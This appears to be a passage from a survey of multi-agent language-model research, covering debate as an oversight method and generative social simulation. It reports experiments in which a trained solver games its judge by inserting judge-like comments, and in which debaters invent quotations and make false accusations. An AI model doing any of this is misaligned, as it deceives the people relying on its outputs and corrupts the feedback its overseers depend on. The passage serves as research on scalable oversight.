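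Consultancy can be an easy baseline for debate to beat. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes an experiment in which an AI judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. If such a judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, it is right in 90% of the honest cases and 10% of the dishonest ones, an average of 50%. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) found that judges did worse with consultancy than with no adviser at all. A study that compares debate only with consultancy may therefore show only that debate harms the judge's accuracy less than consultancy does.

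### Hidden evidence and visible evidence

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported one of the most encouraging results. Two models argued about a long story that the judge could not read, and could support their answers with verified quotations from it. Language-model judges reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% without the debate, and human judges reached 88%, up from 60%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

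These judges lacked the text, so the debate may have helped mainly by giving them quotations from it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters but less ability. It compared debate, consultancy and a judge answering alone on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, but on tasks without hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat the judge answering alone.

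Later studies look more closely at the judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used 100 pairs of statements about ten unfamiliar developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one defending the true statement and the other the false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Each person judged one debate, and about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The table shows judges' accuracy before and after hearing the arguments. The language-model judges in it received no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

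| Study | Judge | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | Not tested |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | Not tested |

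The human judges improved in both studies, but in the study by Carro and colleagues they began below 50% accuracy because so many had a mistaken belief. After the debate, their accuracy corresponded to 53 right answers out of 92, which isn't clearly better than the 46 expected from guessing. So debate corrected many mistaken people without making the judges reliable. Combining several people's verdicts after the debate, with more weight on confident ones, gave the right answer 65.3% of the time.

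Debate most clearly lowered accuracy for the small model Gemma-3-4B, which chose the right statement 72.3% of the time before the debate and did no better than chance afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse, although that drop could be due to chance. Debate sometimes reinforced a judge's existing mistake. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debates.

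### When a critic helps a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic comments on it, and a weaker model, which sees the whole problem, judges whether the solution is right. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two.

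The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges often summarised its objections without testing them. This pattern is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a general rule.

The score in this study, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A reader of the forum post *When does debate help a weak judge* pointed out that such scores can rise even if the judge learns nothing. If half of the solutions are right, a judge that approves 90% of all solutions at random gets a macro-F1 of about 0.40, and one that approves half at random gets 0.50. But approving fewer solutions at random would also mean rejecting more of the right ones. Elasky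 and colleagues found that approvals of wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while rejections of right ones stayed roughly the same, so the improvement seems to be real.

It is less clear that the opposition caused it. The critic could agree with the solution, and both agents could win. Removing the later rounds, in which the agents answered each other, made no measurable difference. The results are good evidence that showing a judge an independent criticism helps, but they don't test the zero-sum game.

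Cooperation may work better than debate when the judge is weak enough. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which the two advisers work through their disagreement together. The cooperative method beat debate by an average of 6.3% with the weakest judge, but lost by 3.7% and 2.8% with the stronger ones. These figures come from only one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

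### Training the debaters

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most of these experiments prompted already-trained models to debate. An early test of the training method, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 points.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. In the baseline, a solver, Alice, worked alone, and her reward was the share of verdicts in her favour. In the debate version, a critic, Bob, argued against each solution and received the remaining share. If six of the eight verdicts favoured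 Alice, she got 0.75 and Bob got 0.25.

Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (*reward hacking*). She inserted comments written to look like the judge's, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her solutions. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell from its peak of 72.6%. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. When Kenton and colleagues replaced the judge with an answer key, accuracy reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training with perfect feedback. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

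The debate worked only with a limit on the length of Bob's criticisms. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. Even with the limit, Bob learned to nitpick. One prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded for defeating them, and by the end of training he rarely conceded.

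With an even weaker judge, Bob often invented quotations or falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. The judge was more reliable when Alice could reply, although she also resorted to capital letters and accusations. In this experiment, a false criticism could beat a correct solution until someone answered it, so the number of turns matters more when the judge is weak.

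### Flaws that nobody can find

Sometimes an honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem in *Debate update*. Around 2020, they tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges, and found that dishonest debaters could often produce arguments with a fatal but well-hidden flaw.

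To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater uses the subclaim to support the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. So the argument almost certainly contains a false step, but neither debater necessarily knows which one it is.

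When a long argument contains a flaw that the honest debater can't locate, the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge can't easily tell which argument is flawed. This undermines the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because refuting this kind of lie may take far more work than making it up.

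Factoring gives a clean mathematical version. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can use a quick test to show that at least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could reliably identify the false one, range after range, could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate in practice, since the judge could see that the quick test has a much simpler proof. Their physics arguments gave the judge no such clue.

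### Estimating the chance of a flaw

One way to avoid the problem is to make the debaters write out a complete argument that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates of this kind that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But requiring the complete argument loses the advantage of following a single line of argument.

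*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single line of argument but changes the critic's role. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains in proportion to his error, and if she is wrong, she loses. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

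Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This is enough to reject the conclusion without finding the flaw. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time, but the tenth time she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing:

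0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't exploit by more than a small amount on average. He needs more computation than Alice, but not prohibitively more. Their bound on this computation grows quickly with the number of subclaims q, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The debaters therefore have to break problems into only a few parts at a time.

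The protocol also works best for arguments that don't depend on every detail. An argument is *ρ-stable* if giving each subclaim a chance ε of being wrong changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. If the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do, at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is only 4.

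An honest Alice can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At depth 3, this minimum is 1/256 for the claim about the drug and 1/10,000 for the chain of ten. The protocol may reject a true claim that has only fragile arguments behind it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the alternative is to approve false claims that have equally fragile arguments.

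The reply is still mostly theoretical. An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who have since joined as authors found and corrected the error. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play the game, but the models barely learned it, so the attempt is little evidence of whether the protocol would stop obfuscation by stronger models.

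### Opponents who share a goal

The MAD system by Liang and colleagues falls between aggregated and adversarial debate. Motger and colleagues quote a definition in which its two opposed debaters argue in a state of "tit for tat". After each round, the judge decides whether the debaters have reached a satisfactory solution. If they haven't reached one by the last round, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript.

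Liang and colleagues argue that once a model is confident in its answer, even a wrong one, it struggles to produce new ideas by reflecting alone. An opponent is meant to solve this problem by forcing other possibilities into the discussion. Liang and colleagues found that modest opposition worked best, whereas in a true contest a debater should attack as effectively as possible.

MAD doesn't reward its debaters for winning, and its judge, which need not know less than they do, produces the system's answer. Researchers should therefore evaluate MAD as they would an aggregated debate, by comparing it with a single agent and a majority vote that use the same amount of computation. Whether the judge does better with the debate than alone is a separate question, which matters mainly to someone who wants to supervise the debaters.

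### Competition that the task doesn't need

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) added competition to discussions that didn't require it. They gave four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, a shared task, such as finding the answer to a difficult search question. The models debated normally in one condition, while in the other the researchers told them in the prompt that the debate was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would "be removed from the platform".

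The threat made the agents boast more, use more alarmist language and attack one another. Another language model scored this behaviour, which Ma and colleagues call *over-competition*. The score rose from 0.07 to 0.19 on the search questions and from 0.27 to 1.18 when the agents wrote persuasive essays. The essays' score for factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. Accuracy on the search questions fell only from 24% to 20%, and a group of ten models under the same threat scored 23%, so the evidence of harm is much stronger for open-ended tasks.

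The threat made the agents rivals, but the basic version lacked the features that are supposed to make rivalry useful in the debate game. Nobody checked the agents' claims between rounds, and an agent could try to look valuable without refuting anything. Ma and colleagues then added a fair judge that commented on each proposal after every round. Over-competition on the essays fell from 1.18 to 0.71, and the agents' answers to open-ended research questions became more factual, but accuracy on the search questions fell from 20% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the agents converge and discouraged the guessing that a hard search requires.

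## Simulation, where the group's behaviour is what is studied

Ma and colleagues scored both the answers their rival agents gave and how the agents treated one another. In a multi-agent simulation, the result is a pattern in the group's behaviour, such as a rumour reaching half a town or a village splitting into two camps, and there is no answer or piece of work to grade. If an agent forgets to pass the rumour on, that lapse is part of the behaviour being studied.

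### Agent-based modelling

In an *agent-based model*, researchers write a rule for each individual, let many individuals interact and observe the population. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) starts with a version simpler than the chessboard. He arranges 35 stars and 35 zeros in a line at random. If fewer than four of a symbol's eight nearest neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to a place where at least four are. When a star moves, the stars around its old position lose a neighbour of their own kind, so some of them may have to move too.

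According to an article in American Scientist, families in Schelling's model who would be happy with an even mix end up in enclaves where about 80% of their neighbours are like them. Schelling concluded that one usually can't infer individual motives from a group's pattern, so a divided city doesn't show that its residents wanted division.

The model also does not show why any actual city is divided. Schelling deliberately left out organised exclusion and the economic sorting of rich from poor, and he did not claim that either was less powerful than individual choice. *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. Producing a pattern from a rule in a simulation proves that the rule is sufficient to produce it, but the real pattern may have a different cause.

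Later models gave the agents more to do. Epstein and Axtell's *Growing Artificial Societies* describes Sugarscape, a program that places agents on a landscape of sugar. Each agent has its own range of vision, speed and metabolism. It looks as far as it can, goes to the spot with the most sugar and eats it. Moving burns sugar, and an agent that runs out dies. Epstein and Axtell report that group formation, trade, combat and the spread of culture arise from simple local rules like these.

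In these models, a researcher can read the rule, change one number and run the model again. If stars need three similar neighbours instead of four, any difference in the result comes from that change. With language-model agents, a prompt replaces most of the rule. The agents can do things that nobody programmed, such as turning down an invitation because of a deadline, but the researcher can't read the rule behind that choice. This makes it much harder to trace a pattern in the group's behaviour to its cause.

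### A town of 25 agents

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early simulation with language models, a town of 25 agents. The town was a small video-game world with houses, a café, shops and a college. Each agent started with a one-paragraph description of its job, character and acquaintances, and ran on a version of ChatGPT that is now long out of date.

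The harness stores everything an agent perceives as a dated sentence, such as "the refrigerator is empty". These records soon outgrow the prompt, so the harness scores each memory and includes only the highest-scoring ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling. Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the memory. The model rates each new memory's importance from 1 to 10, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the memory and the current situation. When a friend asks about the evening, an invitation from yesterday might score 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.2, while wiping a table a minute ago scores 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.

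The agent *reflects* when enough important events have accumulated, which happens two or three times a day. The model reads the 100 most recent memories and proposes three questions about them. The harness retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model writes general conclusions, listing the memories that support them, which are then stored as memories too. Without reflection, a student called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he met most often, although they only ever passed each other in the dormitory. With reflection, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

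The model also plans each agent's day, first outlining it in five to eight parts, then dividing these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, an agent named Klaus ate lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1 pm. At every time step, the model receives an agent's latest observations and decides whether the agent should continue with the plan or react. If the agent reacts by talking to another agent, the model writes the conversation one turn at a time, using what each agent remembers about the other.

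Park and colleagues gave one agent, the café owner Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and gave another agent, Maria, a crush on Klaus. Over two days of game time, Isabella invited friends and customers and decorated the café with Maria's help, and Maria asked Klaus to come with her. At the end, the researchers interviewed all 25 agents and checked the answers against the agents' memories. Thirteen, including Isabella, knew about the party. Five of the twelve she had invited came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they had other commitments, and four had expressed interest but never planned to go.

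Park and colleagues report that five of the twelve invited agents turned up at the café, as evidence that the agents could coordinate without a script. That turnout would have been poor if the purpose had been to fill the café. They also report that the share of pairs who knew each other rose from 17% to 74%. These figures come from one run, so they don't show how much the outcome would vary between runs.

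The more controlled part of the study tested agents individually. A hundred people ranked the agents' interview answers by believability, and preferred the full design to versions without reflection, planning or memory. But believable agents may still not behave as people would. Isabella rarely rejected a suggestion for her party, even a professional networking event, and Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training made the agents too cooperative.

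### A network of thousands

More recent agent societies are far larger. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, describe Moltbook, a social network only for agents, where tens of thousands of agents have reportedly developed forms of government, token-based economies, tribal identities and a religion.

Larger populations make such results more striking but also harder to interpret. Park and colleagues wrote all 25 descriptions in their town, so they know that only Isabella started with the idea of a party. Calling Moltbook's religion emergent would require knowing that no agent's instructions had asked for one, which can't be determined from the posts alone.

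Li and Tao also warn against attributing all of a group's behaviour to what agents say to one another. The environment determines what each agent sees and which actions it can take, and the same population may behave very differently under another recommendation system or set of voting rules. A belief could spread because agents find it persuasive, or because the site keeps showing them the same post. Distinguishing the two would require a second run that selects posts differently, which is easy in a laboratory but not on a live network.

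### Four aims behind one name

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a paper on the validity of simulation research, distinguishes four reasons for running simulations. The table applies them to the village of fishers from the first section.

| Aim | Question about the lake | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| See whether human social behaviour arises unprompted | Do the agents settle on a quota that no prompt mentions? | The models |
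| Test whether a factor would move people | Would a monthly meeting make real fishers take less? | People |
| Engineer a society that shows a target behaviour | Which prompts keep the lake full? | The design |
| Describe AI societies as such | How do these agents divide the catch? | The agent society |

If the agents agree on a quota in 95 of 100 runs, that is a finding for anyone studying whether models cooperate unprompted or how societies of agents behave. It holds whether or not human villages keep to quotas.

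The agents' compliance with the quota isn't evidence of how people would behave, because the agents may have kept it for reasons that don't apply to people. Their training may have made them agreeable, as Park and colleagues suspected had happened with their own agents. They may also have recognised a textbook problem about overfishing. In the audit reported in *The PIMMUR Principles*, current models identified the experiment from the instructions in 65.2% of cases. A fisher in debt may not know the textbook problem and may have strong reasons to cheat.

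Predicting the effect of a meeting on people is much harder. If the agents take 12 tonnes each without meetings and 10 with them, while real fishers take 20 and 11, the simulation comes close to the human catch with meetings but underestimates the effect of the meetings, at 2 tonnes instead of 9. A researcher who compared only the villages with meetings would miss this error. Li and Tao similarly argue that an agent can sound like a voter or a patient without deciding as one would when incentives change.

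The standard is looser when the aim is engineering. A designer who wants to keep the lake full can tell every agent to respect the quota, although nobody could then claim that the quota arose spontaneously. The same prompt would ruin a study of whether agents cooperate unprompted. Readers therefore need to know the aim before they can judge the prompts, and they can't learn it from a title that mentions only "social simulation".

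### Goals, theories and open-ended towns

Simulations also differ in how much structure the agents receive. The lake simulation is *goal-structured* because its agents have definite payoffs, while Isabella's town is *open-ended*. Ye and colleagues divide open-ended simulations into those that follow a theory and those that don't. A study of opinions on a network can use theory to decide who influences whom and what patterns to look for, such as clusters of like-minded agents. In a town like Isabella's, the patterns come from the agents' conversations, memories and movements, and the researchers may not know beforehand what they will be.

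In the lake simulation, researchers can measure how far the group overfishes by comparing each agent's catch with the sustainable 10 tonnes, but they have no such figure for the number of guests at Isabella's party. Ye and colleagues expect robustness to be hardest to check when a simulation is open-ended and has no theory to constrain it.

Some researchers would accept that drawback. In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed tasks and narrow metrics suppress the changes that make societies interesting, such as new norms and institutions. They welcome unpredictability. This is persuasive advice on where to look for new behaviour, but a surprising result could also come from an accident of wording or sampling, and researchers have to rule out more such accidents when the agents have more freedom.

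### Why a poll of personas is not enough

Many studies give a model a thousand personas, ask each the same survey question and add up the answers. If 620 support a fishing quota, the researchers have a figure for the group that may be a useful forecast of a real poll. But the personas never affect one another, so the researchers could remove half of them, or collect the answers in any order, without changing the others' answers.

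Li and Tao count simulated opinion polls as collective simulation, which is reasonable if "collective" refers to the population that the answers represent. Ye and colleagues' definition excludes such polls because the personas don't interact. A poll can estimate how opinions are distributed, but not how a rumour or a norm changes them.

Some studies of herd behaviour tell a single agent that ten others chose option A, then ask for its choice. *The PIMMUR Principles* calls this pseudo-interaction, because the ten others don't exist and can't respond. Such a test can show how susceptible one agent is to pressure, but not whether a herd would form.

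Agents can still affect one another through a statistic if it depends on what they did, as the amount of fish left in the lake does. The same could apply to a growing network in which each new agent sees only how many friends the others have, if earlier agents' choices produced those counts. Each choice would then affect later ones, even though no agent sends a message.

### What "emergent" can mean

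Researchers often call the patterns in their simulations emergent, a word with more than one meaning. In the 1990s the philosopher Mark Bedau used *weak emergence* to describe a pattern that follows entirely from a system's parts and their rules but can be derived only by simulating the system. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, contrast this with strong emergence, which would require new laws or assumptions. Language-model agents don't seem to require either, because their behaviour follows from the models, the prompts, the code and the random sampling.

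Weak emergence is an easy standard for these simulations to meet, however, because usually nobody can work out what a language model will write without running it. Even one agent's reply to one question might qualify. The definition in the first section is stricter and requires a group-level pattern that comes from interaction, not from anyone's instructions.

By this definition, Isabella's party was not emergent, because the researchers gave her the idea. The spread of the news to twelve other agents was emergent, because it depended on a series of conversations that nobody scripted. The agents' politeness was widespread, but it wasn't emergent if it came from the model's training. If the researchers had prevented the agents from talking to each other, the news could not have spread, but each agent would presumably have been just as polite to an interviewer.

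La Malfa and colleagues found that few researchers make such distinctions. Of more than 60 papers from 2023 to 2025 that mention emergent behaviour, only a few defined clear metrics for it. Most described the behaviour and reported the most notable examples. La Malfa and colleagues make this criticism of Park and colleagues, who never formally define emergence, and of a study of agent societies in the game Minecraft that claims milestones toward an AI civilisation. They conclude that the field has no systematic definition of emergent behaviour and no proper benchmarks for it.

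La Malfa and colleagues suggest distinguishing behaviour that relates to the agents' assigned goals from behaviour that goes beyond them. If agents have to maximise productivity, cheating the scoring would be the first kind and spontaneously forming a new goal would be the second. This distinction would be easier to measure than surprise. They also relate the two kinds to weak and strong emergence, which fits less well, because a new goal would still follow from the models and prompts and would therefore be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

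They also present the opposing view that benchmarks are the wrong way to identify emergence. Biologists recognised flocks of birds and ant colonies as emergent by observing them, and economists treat market crashes in the same way. This is a fair objection to requiring a target score, but researchers still need some comparison to show whether the agents would have behaved the same way separately. That is often unclear for agents, whereas anyone can see that a single bird doesn't form a flock.

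### The guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers a statistical test. It uses a game in which ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must sum to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many agents there are.

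Ten agents that all reason alike will usually get stuck. If the target total is 203, they get 200 when they all guess 20, which is too low, and 210 when they all guess 21, which is too high. To win, they have to guess different numbers, for example with three guessing 21 and seven guessing 20.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended starting from the middle of the remaining range. The second prompt added a persona for each agent, and the third added a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

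The test checks for *synergy*, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. Suppose a light is on exactly when two switches are in different positions. Knowing the position of one switch tells you nothing about the light, but knowing both tells you whether it is on. *Redundancy* is information that each source provides by itself, as when two switches always move together and the light is on exactly when they are up.

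One version of the test compares the group with its members:

S = I(V(t); V(t + 1)) − Σₖ I(Xₖ(t); V(t + 1))

V(t) is the group's error in round t, Xₖ(t) is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target, and I measures, in bits, how much information one quantity gives about another. If the group's error gives 0.5 bits about the next error and each of the ten agents' guesses gives 0.02, then S = 0.5 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.3. A positive score indicates synergy. A negative score doesn't rule out synergy, because information shared by several agents is subtracted more than once. If all ten guesses give the same 0.08 bits, for example, those bits are subtracted ten times and S is −0.3.

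Another version looks at pairs of agents and isolates the synergy in how their current guesses predict their next ones. Riedl compares the scores with those from shuffled data to show how much apparent synergy would arise by chance.

About 3.5% of groups passed the first version individually at the 5% significance level, no more than expected by chance. The evidence was very strong when Riedl combined all the groups, so this version may detect a tendency across hundreds of groups but can't show it in a particular one. The pair version was more sensitive, with about 32% of groups passing. The table shows this result and three others. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, so a small value is evidence of an effect.

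| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Pair synergy with finer categories, time trend removed | p = 0.0004 | p = 0.000003 | p = 0.991 |
| Pair synergy with finer categories, compared with agents that only follow the feedback | p = 0.999 | p = 0.896 | p = 0.025 |
| Information that three agents give about the group's next error | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p < 0.000001 |

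The two middle rows give opposite results. After removing a simple trend over time, Riedl found synergy in every condition except the one in which agents thought about each other. Only that condition showed synergy when the comparison was with simulated agents that search mechanically from the feedback. Riedl prefers this second, stricter comparison because it removes what independent agents would do anyway, and attributes the condition's failure to show synergy in the first comparison to sparse data. That is plausible, but p = 0.025 is modest evidence when a study includes so many tests.

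The bottom row is much more convincing. When agents were told to think about the others, the current guesses of three members better predicted the group's next error. But three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best pair among them, so Riedl attributes this stability to alignment between agents rather than to a more complex pattern. Agents in this condition also differed from one another most consistently, with some guessing high and others low.

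Part of that result came from the prompt, which told agents to consider what roles others might be playing and to adapt their guesses "to complement the group". The agents' attempt to complement one another was therefore not emergent, but which agent guessed high could still be, because the prompt didn't assign the roles.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups with more of both tended to do better. Llama-3.1-70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B mostly kept oscillating between too high and too low. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned endlessly as they tried to reconcile their own search with the group's feedback.

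Riedl stresses that synergy describes how parts relate to a whole and implies nothing about sophisticated thought. The study also covers only one task, which Riedl chose because it rewards complementary behaviour. Applying the test elsewhere would require a numerical record of each agent over many rounds and a group-level measure to predict. A simulated fishing village could provide both, but Isabella's party could not because it happened only once.

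## When a simulated pattern counts as evidence

Suppose the five fishers in the lake simulation settle on a catch of 10 tonnes each, and the researchers want to conclude that talking helps people share a resource. The agreement might not support that conclusion, for several reasons. The researchers might have prompted the agents to be considerate neighbours, in which case the prompt produced the result. The model's training data might have included overfishing experiments, and the model might have reproduced their known results. The agents might agree on the quota when their personas are written as paragraphs but not when they are written as bullet points, even though formatting has no bearing on how people fish. Or the researchers might have compared the catch only with the output of an older mathematical model, not with data from a real village.

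Each fault needs its own check, because rereading the prompt can reveal an instruction but not what the model has memorized or how the agents would respond to a different layout.

Larooij and Törnberg argue in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, a review of 35 papers, that language models have made these checks both harder and more necessary. Even with older rule-based models, researchers could rarely show that a model matched the process it was supposed to represent. As Ye and colleagues summarise the review, language models make the agents more realistic but add new uncertainty. They hide the rules behind the agents' choices, so an agent can become more convincing while researchers know less about why it acted. They also bring cultural biases and a learned politeness from training, and their output varies with chance and with the wording of the prompt.

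### An audit of 576 studies

*The PIMMUR Principles* turns such worries into six requirements, whose initials spell PIMMUR, and applies them to 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The table gives the share of studies that met each requirement, excluding those whose papers gave too little information to tell.

| Principle | Requirement | Met by |
|---|---|---|
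| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to what other agents did, not to figures that the researcher made up | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents toward the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't work out what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
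| Realism | Researchers compare the result with data about people, not just with a theoretical model | 36.1% |

In all, 91.1% of the studies violated at least one principle, and 14 studies (2.4%) met all six.

Minimal control is the hardest of these to apply, because every prompt influences an agent. The auditors asked whether the simulation would still run without a given instruction, and whether the reported effect would then plausibly disappear. Telling agents to talk to their neighbours is part of the procedure, but telling them to be biased in a study of bias is a violation. Similarly, a study can use selfish personas to examine how selfish people behave, but not to test whether people are selfish.

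Language models did much of the judging. The 65.2% recognition rate mentioned earlier comes from the auditors' test of unawareness, which a study failed if at least three of six current models recognised it. Studies of strategic games had the lowest pass rate, 17.3%, presumably because the Prisoner's Dilemma and related games appear in so many textbooks. In an earlier pilot with 39 papers and older models, the recognition rate was only 50.8%, and the auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the two rounds covered different studies, which could explain some of the increase.

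The figure for minimal control is rougher. Six models classified whether each prompt steered the agents, and the auditors compared these classifications with human ones on 33 simulations. Average agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models often misclassified an ordinary personality trait as steering, so they may have marked too many studies as failing. But many papers don't publish their prompts, and the auditors think the true compliance rates are lower than those in the table.

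I would be wrong to read the 91.1% as the share of findings that are false.

 

The principles apply to claims about people, and *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies that only examine how a group of machines behaves. But the audit didn't require studies to compare their agents with people, so some of the 64% that failed on realism may not have needed human data. A single violation also puts a study in the 91.1%, and some violations are easy to fix.

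### Five experiments run again

Rerunning an experiment shows more directly whether a flaw mattered. The PIMMUR researchers reran five published simulations that had complete code available and were said to resemble human behaviour. They chose experiments that violated minimal control or unawareness, so the five aren't a random sample.

The clearest example of a result written into the prompt comes from a simulation of fake news. Two agents start with a false story, and the others meet at random, discuss it and decide whether to believe it. The original prompt told agents that people show confirmation bias and that they "should demonstrate a similar tendency". On average, 56.1% of agents believed the story with this instruction and 32.8% without it. Agents given the instruction repeated it in their reasoning. Without it, agents often asked for independent verification, and in nearly all runs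 with false scientific stories, every agent disbelieved the story within five rounds.

A study of friendships shows how agents can reproduce a social pattern by recalling a theory from training. Social balance theory, which goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, holds that a trio is stable if all three are friends, all three are enemies, or two friends share an enemy. The original prompts listed who was friendly with whom and asked the agents to update their relationships. Under these prompts, 60.7% of trios ended up balanced, and some agents named Heider's theory in their reasoning. When the agents had to infer friendships from conversation instead, only 34.4% of trios ended up balanced. An agent with two friends who disliked each other typically remarked on the problem and stayed friends with both.

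The original figure was weak evidence to begin with. If each pair became friends or enemies at the toss of a coin, five of the eight possible trios would count as balanced, or 62.5%. (This assumes that both members of a pair see their relationship the same way, which agents with separate opinions may not.)

The other three experiments changed less dramatically:

- In a telephone game, 15 agents passed on a message in turn. The original prompt asked them to be as accurate as possible, and without that request the message drifted from its original meaning faster.
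- In a study of herd behaviour, the original prompt stated how many others had chosen each answer. When the agent had to learn this from a discussion, it changed its own answer less often. The odds were 1.54 times as high in the original, which would mean about 40% instead of 30%, for example.
- In a growing social network, the original prompt told each newcomer how many friends everyone had. A few agents collected very many friends while most had few. The same pattern appeared when newcomers chose friends by talking to them.

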